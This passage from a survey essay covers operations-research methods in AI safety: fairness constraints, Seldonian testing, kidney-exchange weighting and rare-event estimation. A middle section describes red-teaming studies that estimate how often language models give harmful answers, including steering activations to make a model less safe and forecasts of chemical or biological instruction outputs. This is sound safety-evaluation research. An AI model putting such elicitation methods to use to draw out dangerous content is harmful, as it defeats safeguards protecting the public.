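Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, noticed that only one of the two players needs a gradient. The learner needs one to update the parameters, but the multipliers depend only on the size of the violation, which a program can count. So they replaced the count with a hinge function for the learner and updated the multipliers using the real rates. If both players used the hinge, someone approved with a score of 3 would count as 1 + 3 = 4 approvals, and the multipliers would respond to a violation that was partly an artifact of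 the hinge.

The method also reduces the number of networks in the mixture. Training produces hundreds or thousands of versions of the network, and a small linear program picks the best mixture of them. Because the linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, the mixture needs at most one more network than there are constraints.

One of their experiments used data that the news organization ProPublica collected on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The groups were Black people, white people, men and women. Among people who reoffended, the share that the network flagged in any group could exceed the overall share by at most 5 percentage points. The table shows by how many points the worst group exceeded that limit.

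| Method | Error on test data | Excess in training | Excess on validation data | Excess on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.1% | 11.5 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Hinge for both players | 36.8% | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Real rates for the multipliers | 31.7% | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.1 |

Using the real rates removed about 90% of the excess on the test data and raised the error by only 0.6 points, while the hinge version raised it by almost 6. But the classifier violated the limit by 8.5 points on the validation data, a separate sample of 612 people that the researchers used to choose training settings, so the good test result was partly luck.

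A problem from Google shows the gap between training and use more clearly. The network had to classify whether two listings describe the same business. It had to recognize at least 95% of true matches in each of 16 countries and meet three other requirements. The mixture met every constraint exactly in training. On the test data, it missed the most violated constraint by 9.0 points, compared with 23.6 points for a network trained without constraints.

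A fairness constraint that a classifier meets on its training data is more likely to fail on new data for minorities with few examples in the training set. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, the sampling error in a group's rate typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group with a hundredth as much data as another has ten times the error.

### Testing the constraint before release

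A developer can respond by checking the limit on data that played no part in training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built this check into the learning algorithm. The user defines a measure g of unwanted behaviour, with g above zero meaning a violation, and chooses a tolerable probability of failure δ. The algorithm must satisfy

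P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Their versions work as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use the second part to compute a confidence bound on g.
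4. Return the model if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The form resembles a chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced to operations research in 1959. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains the difference. Chance-constrained programming assumes that the planner knows the probability distribution and limits the chance that a given decision turns out badly, whereas a Seldonian algorithm works only from data and limits the chance that it returns a bad model.

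Such guarantees need a lot of data. Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that two groups' approval rates differ by at most 5 points. With Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of decisions, the test needs about 1,480 people from each group even if the measured gap is zero. An approximate test based on the normal distribution needs about half as many. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

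In a study of 43,303 students in Brazil, three standard methods used nine entrance exams to predict early university grades. Their predictions were too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a summary by the research group, puts the difference between the two errors at about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05, the limit the user had set, and never returned "no solution found".

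In a second experiment on the same students, classifiers predicted whether a grade average would exceed 3.0 under each of five definitions of fairness. Across 250 trials, the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions. Fairlearn, which implements the method of Agarwal and colleagues, and the method of Zafar and colleagues each failed on at least one. This is good evidence for testing on held-out data, but the other two methods were never guaranteed to meet a limit on new data with 95% probability.

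The test also assumes that future applicants resemble past ones. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research*, the group published an algorithm in 2022 for cases where the mix of people changes after training.

### Older work on fair allocation

Operations researchers had studied fairness as a planning problem before these classifiers existed. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), started from air traffic control. Delays cost US airlines an estimated $10 billion in a year. Researchers had found schedules that would reduce this cost, but the authorities had not used most of them, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off.

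They defined the price of fairness as the share of total benefit that a planner gives up by choosing a fair allocation over the most efficient one. If the most efficient schedule is worth $120 million to the airlines together and the fair one is worth $108 million, the price is 10%. They then proved how high it can go with n parties, each of whom could get the same benefit if the planner cared only about them:

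- Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Its price is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².
- Proportional fairness rejects a change if the percentage losses add up to more than the percentage gains. Its price is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

With four parties the limits are 36% and 25%, and with 100 parties they are 96% and 81%. These worst-case limits hold only if the planner can mix allocations, for example by lottery. Without mixing, the price of fairness can approach 100% even with two parties. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) revisits these bounds, so researchers are still studying the question.

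This research gave planners a way to measure what they give up for fairness, but the methods for classifiers mostly came from other work. Agarwal and colleagues took the duality theory behind their game from optimization, in Rockafellar's 1970 book on convex analysis, and the learning algorithm for playing it from the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

A study of kidney exchanges connects operations research and human values more directly. Patients who have a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors with each other. An exchange has to choose among many possible cycles of swaps, and each person can take part in only one. With a variable x_c that is 1 if cycle c goes ahead and 0 otherwise, and a weight w_c for its value, the integer program is to

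maximize Σ w_c x_c, subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 over the cycles that contain each patient–donor pair.

Committees usually set the weights ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) estimated them from surveys instead. They asked 100 people which features of a patient should count, and the most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between patients in all 28 pairings of eight profiles. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the 70-year-old who was otherwise the same in 56.1%.

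The program always arranged the largest possible number of transplants and used the weights only to choose among plans that reached that number. In simulations, the exact weights mattered little as long as they ranked the profiles in the same order. But compared with no ranking, they substantially changed the chances of a transplant for patients whose pair had a hard-to-match combination of blood types.

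Like RLHF, the study turned people's comparisons into numbers for a machine to maximize. It differs in that no weight, however large, could make the machine choose a plan with fewer transplants. The respondents were online workers, and Freedman and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept that would need input from doctors, patients and policymakers before real use. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addressed differences in people's preferences.

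### Toolkits and their use

Fairness constraints reached practitioners mainly as free software. Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, originally on Microsoft's GitHub account. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents methods for reducing bias, Fairlearn's reductions work with any learning algorithm that has the standard "fit" and "predict" functions of scikit-learn, a popular Python library. An engineer can therefore add a constraint without rewriting the model, but must know each training example's group, which is an obstacle for a company that doesn't record race.

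Cotter and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, released their method within the company's TensorFlow software, where it became the package TensorFlow Constrained Optimization. They argue that "a constraint has absolute meaning" because a demand for 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are. Penalty weights, by contrast, can interact in unexpected ways. The package had uses beyond fairness from the start. Four of the seven experiments used Google's own problems, with limits on, for example, how many decisions may change when a new model replaces an old one.

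Signs of activity since then are uneven. *BiMi Sheets* documented Fairlearn's method in 2025, but as of July 2026 the latest entry on the Seldonian project's news page was from September 2022. Work continues in operations research, where a 2026 editorial in an INFORMS journal, *Responsible AI and Data Science for Social Good*, describes a mixed-integer program from 2025 that trains groups of decision trees while balancing accuracy, simplicity and fairness. None of this shows how many lenders or employers train their models under a fairness constraint, since anyone can download a toolkit and use it only to measure disparities.

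### Whether a gap measures the injustice

Critics object that a classifier can satisfy the formula and still treat people unjustly, and badly written constraints can encourage this. Cotter and colleagues warn against requiring each group's rate of false alarms to be at most 125% of the overall rate. Suppose the rate is 10% for a group with nine-tenths of the people and 20% for the rest. The overall rate is 11%, so the smaller group exceeds the 13.75% limit. If the classifier raises the larger group's rate to 16%, the overall rate becomes 16.4% and the limit rises to 20.5%. The smaller group's 20% rate now meets the constraint, although nobody is better off.

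Limiting the difference between the rates prevents this trick but doesn't correct errors in the labels. Equalized odds relies on records to determine who reoffended. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate that group's offending, and a classifier can satisfy the constraint exactly on those records while still passing on the bias.

Decisions also have later effects that a fairness constraint applied at a single point in time leaves out. The bank that reached demographic parity did so partly by lending to 15 people who would default, and a default can damage a borrower's credit for years. According to the INFORMS editorial, research has moved from fixed constraints towards models of how decisions shape later data and opportunities. In 2022, the Seldonian group published a method that aims to guarantee fairness in longer-term effects.

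The objection is right that no formula certifies a system as just. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address harms the user never considered. But when a bank states a limit, outsiders can check the figure and argue that the bank chose the wrong one. A bank that trains only for accuracy also makes a choice between groups, but does not state it.

### Open-ended text

Every method here relies on decisions that a program can count. A language model that screens job applications makes such decisions, so the same constraints apply to it. But when the model writes a reference letter or explains a medical condition, there is no approval rate to compare.

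A developer could give the model pairs of requests that differ only in a person's name or age, have a second model score the warmth or quality of the answers, and limit the average difference in scores. Held-out tests of harmfulness for chatbots already have this form. But the limit would apply to the scores, and a scoring model with the same prejudices as the first model would find no difference. The developer would also have to choose which qualities to score, and two equally warm answers can still steer one person towards nursing and another towards surgery.

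The INFORMS editorial includes how to build fairness constraints into text generation among its questions for future research. It also describes a method for reducing age bias in language models by combining reinforcement learning, human feedback and debates between AI agents. The editorial concludes that generative models need different tools from classifiers.

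## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer can check a limit on harm against held-out data only if failures are common enough to appear there. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. A failure that occurs once in a million messages would then happen about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of 10,000 answers would almost certainly miss it.

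If a failure has probability p and a tester runs N independent trials, the relative standard error of the observed rate is

√((1 − p) / (Np)).

Estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million failure with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million trials. Even after 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Researchers in simulation, a long-standing part of operations research, faced the same problem when estimating how often networks overload or structures collapse, and they developed methods that need far fewer runs.

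### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Suppose a self-driving car crashes only in fog. Fog occurs on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes on one foggy trip in 100, so the overall risk is one in a million. With importance sampling, the tester simulates fog on half the trips and corrects for it afterwards. Each crash gets a weight equal to the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation:

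estimate = average of [ p(x)/q(x) × F(x) ],

where the tester draws the conditions x from the altered distribution q, p is the true distribution, and F(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Here the weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About one simulated trip in 200 ends in a crash, and 0.005 × 0.0002 is again one in a million. An error of 10% now takes about 20,000 trips.

The method can also give badly wrong estimates. Suppose the car also crashes in clear weather, on one trip in a million. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 simulated trips have clear weather, so 99 tests in 100 would include no such crash and would estimate the total risk at about half its true value. In the hundredth test, the crash would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate to roughly 100 in a million. The altered distribution therefore has to produce every important kind of failure often enough to observe, including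 kinds the tester has not thought of.

The ideal distribution would contain only failures, in their true proportions, but constructing it requires knowing the answer. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 1997, approaches it in steps:

1. Run simulations and rank them by how close they came to failure.
2. Select the worst few, such as the worst 1%, and weight them to correct for the current settings.
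3. Change the settings to make runs like these more likely.
4. Repeat until failures are common, then use the final settings for importance sampling.

### Splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the true distribution and reaches the failure in stages. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it in 1951 in a paper on the transmission of particles, so the idea came from physics. The tester needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and sets a series of levels for it. The probability of failure is then a product:

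P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level).

The tester runs 1,000 simulations and keeps the 100 that came closest to failure, which define the first level. The tester then copies these until there are 1,000 again and makes small random changes so that the copies differ, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the level. The 100 simulations in the new set that came closest to failure define the next level.

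With six levels of probability 0.1 each, the product is one in a million. If each level uses 1,000 runs, it contributes a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, so the relative error of the product is about √(6 × 0.009), or 23%. Direct sampling needs about 19 million runs for the same accuracy, compared with 6,000 here. These figures assume the ideal case, in which the runs at each level are independent. In practice, the copies resemble one another, which increases the error, and every attempted change requires another run.

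### Cars and image classifiers

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method to test self-driving software. The simulation put six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The software drove one, and models that imitated recorded human drivers controlled the other five. Each run's score was its shortest time to collision. The method learned to generate scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

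The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling, a much smaller gain than in the fog example, partly because the search covered about 500 variables. For a time to collision of at most 0.14 seconds, 100,000 simulations with the method gave a probability of 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. The same number of direct simulations gave 20 in a million with a standard error of 14, and 1.3 million direct simulations gave 12 in a million with a standard error of 3. At 0.19 seconds, the method's estimate was 0.108%, compared with 0.133% from the large direct sample. This gap of about 2.5 standard errors could be chance, but importance sampling tends to give low estimates when it seldom simulates some kinds of failure.

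*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used splitting rather than importance sampling, which works poorly with many input variables. The main test checked 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled whether each property held. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated, while direct sampling of 10 billion inputs missed the eight rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling.

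The speedup of about 60 is smaller than the ideal calculation suggests because the experiment made 1,000 changes to each of 10,000 copies, requiring 10 million evaluations per level. The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where it agreed with direct sampling wherever the failure was common enough to compare. An estimate of zero means only that the failure probability is likely below a chosen threshold, whereas a proof would cover all inputs.

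### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied how to estimate the probability that a random input makes a language model choose a particular next token. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of input, such as random English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type, then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could make only about 65,000 calls to the model.

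Two methods for estimating the probability that a language model produces a rare target token use importance sampling. One changes the token probabilities at each position of the input separately, and the other moves through whole inputs by replacing one token at a time. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no input that produces the target token. It records the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each activation into a component along a direction that favours the target and a remainder. Combining every component with every remainder gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is biased if the components and remainders are not independent.

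The table converts the average squared errors into the typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of 5 is still useful when the probabilities span a factor of 10,000. But these figures make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to other tokens' true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose an error measure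 that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and a version of splitting that works on activations. This version of splitting often beat quadratic logit decomposition when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures, because a search can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

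### Harmful answers to a given prompt

The failures that worry developers are very different from single tokens produced by tiny models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers methods for studying rare events in larger models and describes the field as "still in its infancy". Because models choose tokens partly at random, a particular prompt may only sometimes produce a harmful answer, and several groups now estimate how often it does.

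Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling. To estimate such risks with fewer samples, they shift the model's activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They choose the strength of the shift with the cross-entropy method, a technique from operations research, and cite a tutorial on it from the *Annals of Operations Research*.

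On most requests, the failure rate estimated from 1,000 weighted samples matched the rate in 10,000 ordinary samples. This comparison cannot test estimates much below one in 10,000, so their accuracy for rarer failures is unknown.

Liu and colleagues instead apply a form of splitting to unfinished answers. Suppose a model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and its internal activations suggest that five are likely to become harmful. The program makes 50 copies from those five and keeps 50 from the other 95. Each copy from the risky group now has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each of the others has 0.95/50 = 0.019. The model continues all 100, and the program regroups them several times. If three risky copies end up harmful and no others do, the estimate is 0.003. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however badly the program sorts the answers, although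 bad sorting makes it less precise.

### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, use a few hundred test prompts to estimate how risky the worst of many thousands would be. For each prompt they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, even if it is tiny. They then fit a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts, with −ln(−ln p) on one axis and the logarithm of the number of prompts on the other. The method comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, so OR deserves little credit for it.

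Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability p of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. On the fitted line, −ln p shrinks by a third whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

To check such forecasts, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would reply with one specific sentence of instructions, which is quick to compute. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that would occur among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the prompts gave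 an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while their method did so 34% of the time.

A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. None of the checks extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while a real deployment may receive millions of times as many prompts as a test.

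### Requirements left out of training

A model can also fail in ways that its developer never tested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat the intended behaviour as a large population of requirements. Each has a loss between 0 and 1, a distribution of test cases and a limit τ. One requirement for a self-driving car might limit its collision rate when an obstacle appears suddenly. Developers train on a sample of requirements, and the question is how much worse the model does on the rest. The measure for each requirement is

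max(0, average loss − τ)².

The gap they want to estimate is the average of this quantity over the whole population minus its average over the training requirements.

Testing each requirement on only a few cases gives a biased estimate of how badly a model violates it. Suppose a model's loss on each case is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the limit on its average loss is 0.5, so the model just meets the requirement. With one test case, the measured squared violation is 0.25 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.125 although the true violation is zero. With k cases the bias is 1/(8k), and testing more requirements does not reduce it.

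Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Michael Giles published in the journal *Operations Research* in 2008, deals with this using relatively few tests. The tester begins with one case for each of many requirements. For a smaller number of requirements, the tester draws two cases, computes the violation from their average loss, and subtracts the average of the violations computed from each case alone. In the example, the two cases differ half the time, and then the correction is 0 − 0.125. The average correction is −0.0625, which brings the estimate down from 0.125 to 0.0625, the same as testing every requirement on two cases. Further corrections compare four cases with two groups of two, eight with two groups of four, and so on. Both sides of each subtraction use the same cases, so most of the random error cancels, and the corrections that use many cases need only a few requirements.

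To estimate the gap to within ε, testing every requirement equally takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases, while the multilevel method takes on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, equal testing takes a million cases and the multilevel method takes 10,000. Both methods need on the order of 1/ε² new requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on 1/ε² in general, for cases or for requirements.

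These guarantees assume that the developer fixes the model before the test and that the requirements and cases are fresh, independent draws. A developer who changes the model in response to the result needs to run a new test. The gap is also an average, so a requirement that makes up a millionth of the population hardly affects it, and estimating the gap to within a millionth would take about 10^12 cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest giving rare hazards their own requirements, so that they count even if they seldom occur on the road. But somebody still has to think of each hazard and write the requirement, and the theory does not show whether the collection of requirements represents what people want.

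### When the inputs change

Every estimate in this section depends on an assumed source of inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice can matter in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They used splitting to estimate the probability that a random 40-token prompt makes a model produce at least 20,000 tokens. For one Nemotron model, the estimate was 54.5% when they built the prompts from its own token embeddings and 0.9% when they used a small Qwen model's embeddings. The method needs only the model's answers, so they could also test commercial models. At high reasoning settings, they estimated 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They say that such figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting failures in deployment.

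Estimates for a single prompt avoid this assumption but apply only to that prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

If users' behaviour changes but no input becomes more than K times as likely as it was in the test, the probability of failure can rise at most K-fold. For K = 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of failure would rise to at most one in a thousand. CVaR is defined by the same kind of limit on reweighting. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecasts during deployment. Eshra and colleagues point out that OpenAI already tests models on simulated conversations that resemble real use, but it does so by direct evaluation, which is less precise for rare failures.

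No such K exists for attackers, who can send the most dangerous prompt they find as often as they like. Even if that prompt works only once in a million attempts, sending it a million times gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Webb and colleagues accept that, against a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Searching for failures is still useful in that case. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their method finds dangerous situations efficiently even when the traffic model is wrong, although the estimated probabilities of those situations are then wrong too.

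## Why the methods spread slowly into work on language models

The seven methods reached AI safety at different speeds, and some spread much further than others. The gap in the table is the number of years between a main source in operations research (OR) or optimization and an early use in safety.

| Case | Main source | Carried over by | Gap | Main users now | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
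| Adversarial training | Robust optimization, 1998 | Two groups in 2015, then Mądry and colleagues | 17 | Researchers who harden image classifiers | Text has no simple uncertainty set |
| Worst-group training | Data-based ambiguity sets, 2013 | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 6 | Researchers, on images and small language models | Someone must identify the groups |
| Verification | Simplex method, 1947 | The developers of Reluplex, 2017 | 70 | Research groups, with test cases from aviation and power grids | Text has no precise property to prove |
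| Constrained reinforcement learning | Constrained MDPs, 1970 | Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | 47 | Academic groups, on simulated robots | Limits usually hold only on average |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Constrained MDPs, 1970 | Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023 | 53 | Academic groups, mostly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | The cost model makes mistakes |
| Fairness constraints | Convex duality, 1970 | Agarwal and colleagues, 2018 | 48 | Users of free toolkits, in unknown numbers | The program must be able to count decisions |
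| Rare-event estimation | Cross-entropy method, 1997 | O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018 | 21 | Researchers who test driving software and language models | Results depend on the assumed inputs |

The length of each gap depends on which work counts as the source. For worst-group training, the gap is 61 years rather than 6 if the source is Scarf's 1958 inventory problem. Long gaps are also weak evidence that anyone resisted the methods, because deep networks became good enough to need securing only in the 2010s. In six of the seven cases, the first papers to bring the method over appeared between 2015 and 2019.

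The methods moved into research on language models more quickly. Constrained reinforcement learning reached RLHF in six years, and *Safe RLHF* came out less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2024, researchers had also applied worst-group training to people's preferences and rare-event estimation to small language models. Verification has made the least progress with language models.

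The methods appeared in research papers but stalled before reaching the training of leading models. Adversarial training came closest, since developers do train on troublesome prompts, but they don't state an uncertainty set. Working engineers adopted fairness constraints only for classifiers. None of the methods that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published for balancing helpfulness against harm adjusts a penalty until harm meets a limit. The question is why mainstream alignment work took up so little of this research.

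### How often the methods appear in research priorities

Three documents from 2025 indicate what alignment researchers were doing or wanted others to do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into research agendas. It covers technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended effects, so it mostly leaves out work on flight controllers and loan decisions.

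The output counts in the *Shallow review* total 772 across 74 agendas, excluding the separate lists for companies and counting a paper each time it appears. No agenda is named after any of the seven methods. Four have related aims: guaranteed-safe AI, which seeks proofs that a system meets a formal specification (5 outputs); heuristic explanations, which include estimates of the probability of rare model outputs (5); asymptotic guarantees (4); and the safety of reinforcement learning (11). Together they account for 25 outputs, about 3% of the total. Attempts to make models misbehave account for 57, and sparse coding, a technique for interpreting what happens inside a network, accounts for 44.

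Counting titles gives a similar result. The review lists about 250 titles, including repeats, for the leading companies and for "black-box safety", which mostly works with a model's behaviour rather than its internals. Four name one of the seven methods or a close relative: distributionally robust preference optimization, adversarial training, minimax regret and forecasts of rare behaviour. A looser count might add a paper on "constrained knowledge unlearning". Counting titles underestimates how often the methods are used, because a paper can use a Lagrange multiplier without mentioning it in the title.

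Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* poses 19 research questions, on topics from measuring alignment to making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A search of its running text found no mention of the seven methods, Lagrange multipliers or operations research. The nearest match is a passage on groups of interacting AI agents, where Anthropic suggests either restricting what the agents may do or rewarding cooperative behaviour. This is the familiar choice between a constraint and an incentive, and Anthropic recommends using game theory for it.

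O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on how much solving the area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded, and 76 areas received enough ratings to be ranked. The descriptions of seven areas mention adversarial training, formal verification of AI systems or safety constraints in reinforcement learning. Five of these areas ranked 42nd, 45th, 54th, 65th and 73rd. The other two, along with all six areas on fairness, received too few ratings.

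Formal verification scored 3.82 for importance but only 3.09 for expected progress, so respondents seem to have doubted that it would work soon more than they doubted its importance. Of the ranked areas, they disagreed most about verifiable AI architectures. Managing conflicts between values, which the survey describes as including multi-objective optimization, did well, coming tenth. Only four people rated it, compared with 11 for formal verification, so small differences in rank mean little.

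Proof is more prominent in broader research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has a separate section on verification, alongside sections on specifying a system and building it.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

Much of this pattern fits the view that requirements such as "do no harm" are hard to state formally. Verification and fairness constraints work where engineers can write an inequality or count decisions, but neither method carries over to open-ended text.

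OR researchers have met the same difficulty outside language models. In September 2021 INFORMS, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on AI and the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) began a series of workshops to bring the two fields together. The CCC's *Artificial Intelligence Operations Research Workshop 1 Report Out* describes robust optimization as more mature than AI's own approaches to resilience, but says the techniques "go somewhat unused" because the uncertainty that defines an uncertainty set is hard to measure. Participants in another discussion blamed many AI failures on badly specified objectives.

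The difficulty of defining harm explains why proofs have not reached chatbots, and it weakens any method that relies on a score for harm. But it does not explain why a developer who already has a score would choose a weight over a limit on the average. Constrained fine-tuning needs a score, which a developer can learn from human judgments, and a number for the highest acceptable average. Meta had a learned safety score for Llama 2, and OpenAI had rules that a language model could check, so both companies had done the hard part of the specification and could have added a limit.

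### Solvers and broken guarantees

Another common explanation is that OR's solvers cannot handle frontier models. This is true of verification, where the leading programs now use other methods for most of the work solvers used to do. Participants in the 2021 workshop also complained that research was harder because popular solvers such as Gurobi were not freely available as open-source software.

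But most of the other methods don't need a solver. Updating a Lagrange multiplier or a set of group weights takes little arithmetic, and importance sampling needs only more answers from the model or an altered copy of it. So scale is a good explanation for the slow spread in one of the seven cases.

Guarantees that rest on false assumptions are a more general problem, since deep networks violate the assumptions behind the theory of both adversarial training and group DRO. Alignment theorists who work on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety process would succeed given unlimited data, time and network capacity. Arb Research sums up the thinking behind this work as "Formal verification may be too hard".

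Adversarial training spread further than any of the other methods, even though its guarantees did not hold, because it worked against real attacks. Constrained Policy Optimization had an unusually detailed bound on constraint violations, but it performed worse than simple Lagrange multiplier methods on OpenAI's benchmark, and RLHF has no guarantee. Developers evidently judge methods by results. The loss of a guarantee still matters when an unfamiliar method performs about as well as a familiar one, because the guarantee was the main reason to prefer the unfamiliar method.

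### The case against fixed penalties

Fixed penalties are familiar and don't require changes to the rest of the training program. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that they are the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They do not object to penalties for preferences, or to penalties that apply only when a requirement is violated.

Their main example has one variable, x, between 0 and π/2. The task is to

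minimize cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε.

Take ε = 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best choice is the largest permitted x, which is π/6, where the cosine is 0.87. With a penalty of weight c, the program instead minimizes

cos x + c sin x.

The graph of this function is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight c below 1 therefore leads to x = π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is at its maximum. No weight leads to x = π/6, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier, 0.58.

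The solvent plant and the delivery robot also jumped between extremes, and mixing the extremes solved the problem. Here, choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half also meets the limit on average, and the average cosine of 0.5 is better than 0.87. But this mixture breaks the limit half the time. The example is therefore a strong argument against fixed penalties when a single model has to meet the limit, but a weak one when an average over several models is good enough.

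Ordinary multiplier updates fail on the example as well, because the program faces an arch at every price. Ramirez and colleagues added the proportional term of a PID controller. This is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a charge on the squared distance from the limit:

(k/2) × (sin x − 0.5)².

The curve has a curvature of −1.15 at x = π/6 and this term adds 0.75k, so π/6 becomes a local minimum once k exceeds about 1.54. When the term was strong enough, their method found the right x for every limit they tested.

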